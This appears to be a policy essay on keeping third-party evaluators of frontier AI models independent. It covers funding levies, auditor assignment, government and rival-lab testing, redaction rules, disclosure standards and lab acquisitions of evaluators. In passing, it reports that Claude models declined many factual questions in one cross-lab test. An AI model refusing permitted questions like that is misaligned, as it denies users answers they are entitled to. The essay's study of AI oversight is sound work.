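A pooled fund would separate an evaluator's income from any single lab. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier labs would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money, but it is the labs' own industry body, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate". If the labs ran the fund, evaluators would have to please all of them instead of one. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests nonprofit auditors that take money from companies, governments and donors without depending on any one of them, and that have no company representatives on their boards.

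A lab can't stop paying a levy when it dislikes a report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a power plant's owner can't dismiss the inspectors who work there. A 0.2% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, at September 2026 rates, would raise at least $210 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest about as much, $200 million a year, in evaluation with Accenture, so the labs could afford the levy. Legislators would still have to pass it and resist pressure to cut it.

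Governments can also do the testing themselves. The UK's AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on fees from labs, but it has relied on their cooperation for access. The US Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A government evaluator can be independent of the labs and still tell the public very little. The White House would share its voluntary framework for vetting models only with participating companies, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and want investment.

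The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has a more open programme. It tests models on data that developers haven't used in training, measures them all in the same way and publishes the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the way companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which NIST's programme avoids. But taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away.

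A lab that chooses its own auditor can favor lenient ones, even if the money comes from an independent source. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from labs that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have no reason to build a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat experiment supports this, although it tested assignment only alongside other reforms, and the factories there couldn't opt out.

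Assignment also needs a reasonable number of evaluators. If only four groups can test a model for deception, and two of them have recently exchanged staff with the lab, the clearinghouse can choose only between the other two. The Federation's proposal therefore includes funding for new auditors. Until they exist, a clearinghouse could at least stop a lab from dropping an evaluator after a bad report.

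### Testing by rivals

Another lab has the skill, computers and money to test a frontier model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies also came close to agreeing on stress tests.

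A competitor is independent in that it doesn't need the other lab's fee or goodwill, and it gains customers if it exposes a fault. That also gives it a reason to exaggerate faults or choose tests that its own model passes. In 2025, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, so the results weren't simply self-serving. But if each lab can embarrass the other, both may prefer to test leniently. They also share an interest in persuading the public that frontier models are safe. And each will be reluctant to show the other an unreleased model.

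These problems would be smaller if a neutral body chose the tests and published both sets of results. Rivals could then contribute expertise that small evaluators lack, and the bank would get a comparison that neither lab had designed.

### Who decides what readers see

Under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, labs could remove information only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. These fixed categories would rule out redactions made purely to avoid embarrassment. They might not have changed much in METR's November report, because Anthropic could have classed details of its research as intellectual property. The time limit could matter more, because if those details lose their commercial value within a year or so, METR could publish them then and other experts could check its reasoning.

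Evaluators also need the right to describe what a report leaves out. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California committee quotes, would have them say publicly whether a lab's redactions to its risk report were appropriate and how much they mattered. SB 813 has a similar rule for the yearly reports that designated verifiers must file about their methods and funding. A verifier that redacts such a report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. If the same rule applied to evaluations of labs, a court or regulator could later check whether a redaction was honest.

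But somebody outside the lab must have the authority to read the original report. Anthropic refused to show METR's unredacted report to a British parliamentary committee. Under the Illinois bill, the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency could read the auditor's full report while the public got a summary, which would help the regulator more than the bank.

The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which an evaluator works. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it with a checklist in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Evaluators use the standard to state who controlled, paid and employed them, and Transluce has promised to document its work at OpenAI this way. The standard costs almost nothing to adopt, and readers can compare different evaluators' answers.

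Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. On its checklist, evaluators state whether any of their staff also work for the lab or a direct competitor, which misses people who have just left and people with a job offer. During METR's autumn study of Anthropic, one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". By contrast, the journal PNAS asks contributors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Another gap is that AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the lab it assesses, but not by that lab's rivals. Goodfire would have to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds in it, but could go on assessing OpenAI.

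The Forum could close both gaps with a few extra questions. Bak-Coleman's other main criticism is harder to address, because no checklist can reveal whether an evaluator softened a report in the hope of being invited back. Only a rule that prevents the lab from deciding whether to invite the evaluator back would remove that temptation.

### When a lab wants to buy the checker

Competition authorities could block a lab's purchase of an evaluator or attach conditions to it, but they may never review the deal. In 2026, American law generally required companies to report only deals worth more than about $134 million. Promptfoo's sale may have fallen below that threshold, given its reported value of $86 million. Europe's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to tell the European Commission whenever they buy a digital company, and legislators could extend that duty to frontier labs.

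Merger rules can apply even when a company hires a team without buying the team's employer. In 2024 the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft had entered a merger by hiring most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, although it then cleared the deal.

Authorities that do review a deal mainly ask whether it would reduce competition. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo would probably have passed, because customers can get other testing tools free. Merger law isn't designed to assess whether people will still trust the tool's results. An authority with a broader legal test could require a lab to keep supporting rivals' models for, say, ten years, or to let outsiders check whether the tool had become easier on the lab's own models. Founders would bear part of the burden, because they often count on selling their company and might find it harder to raise money.

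An open-source licence like Promptfoo's protects users without the need for a regulator, and a foundation like the one that now looks after OpenSearch could take over a neglected project. But the maker gives up some control, as Elastic found when Amazon sold Elastic's software. A licence also does little to help an evaluator who needs access to unreleased models.

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but a lab can still hire its staff. Apollo is a public benefit corporation, so it has shareholders who can sell. OpenAI's business and Anthropic have the same legal form, so that form evidently doesn't free a company from commercial pressure. Apollo could get more protection by giving a separate foundation the power to veto a sale, but this would make it less attractive to investors.

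### Objections and replies

Wider access increases the risk that someone will leak or steal a lab's models, methods or customer data. Evaluators can also cause accidents, as AISI did when it tested Mythos 5. Supporters of access reply that embedded evaluators can work on the lab's own equipment, and the AI Evaluator Forum would exempt customers' data. Six METR staff add little to the risk from the thousands of people who already work at Anthropic. California's agency will have to consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides whether to suspend a verifier. The risk grows if every evaluator in the country can demand access, which is one argument for licensing them.

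Licensing and audits take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The Illinois bill exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing uses a threshold of computing power instead, which would cover such a company but leave it to pay for its own audit. A levy based on revenue could cover that cost.

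The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations also objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", in a letter that the committee's analysis quotes. Supporters of SB 813 answered that the state had to define a competent auditor before anyone could require one. TechNet, one of the three associations, added that different rules in California, Ohio and Connecticut could conflict. The final law tries to limit duplication by accepting reports that developers have prepared for similar rules elsewhere. OpenAI told California it would prefer a federal requirement but considered the state's laws a step in the right direction.

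Licensed auditors may end up checking only whether a lab followed its own safety framework, in which case a lab with a weak framework would pass. The federal draft is meant to prevent this by having verifiers judge whether the framework is adequate. Repeat tests by a second evaluator would also help, as would a label showing how deep the audit went. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes a proposed scale of assurance levels on which the lowest level, some outside testing with limited access, resembles what labs already arranged at the time.

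According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

Rules could also protect existing evaluators from competition. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share funders and people. One METR board member, for instance, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. The EU's AI Office discussed its scoring system with 19 organisations chosen partly for their experience, some of which may later be scored under it. Regulators need experienced advisers, but they can publish their criteria and open them to comment.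 New evaluators can also learn from government institutes such as AISI (2026), which has released a playbook of its engineering methods.

The labs themselves may benefit most from rules they help to write. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning industry control of its own regulation. Large labs can absorb costs that would hurt a newcomer, but thresholds like the one in Illinois would spare most newcomers. Influence over the drafting is a more serious concern. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the White House's testing framework before it was finished. Smaller labs were unhappy that the rules stayed private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).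 Publishing the framework would let them see whether it favours their larger rivals.
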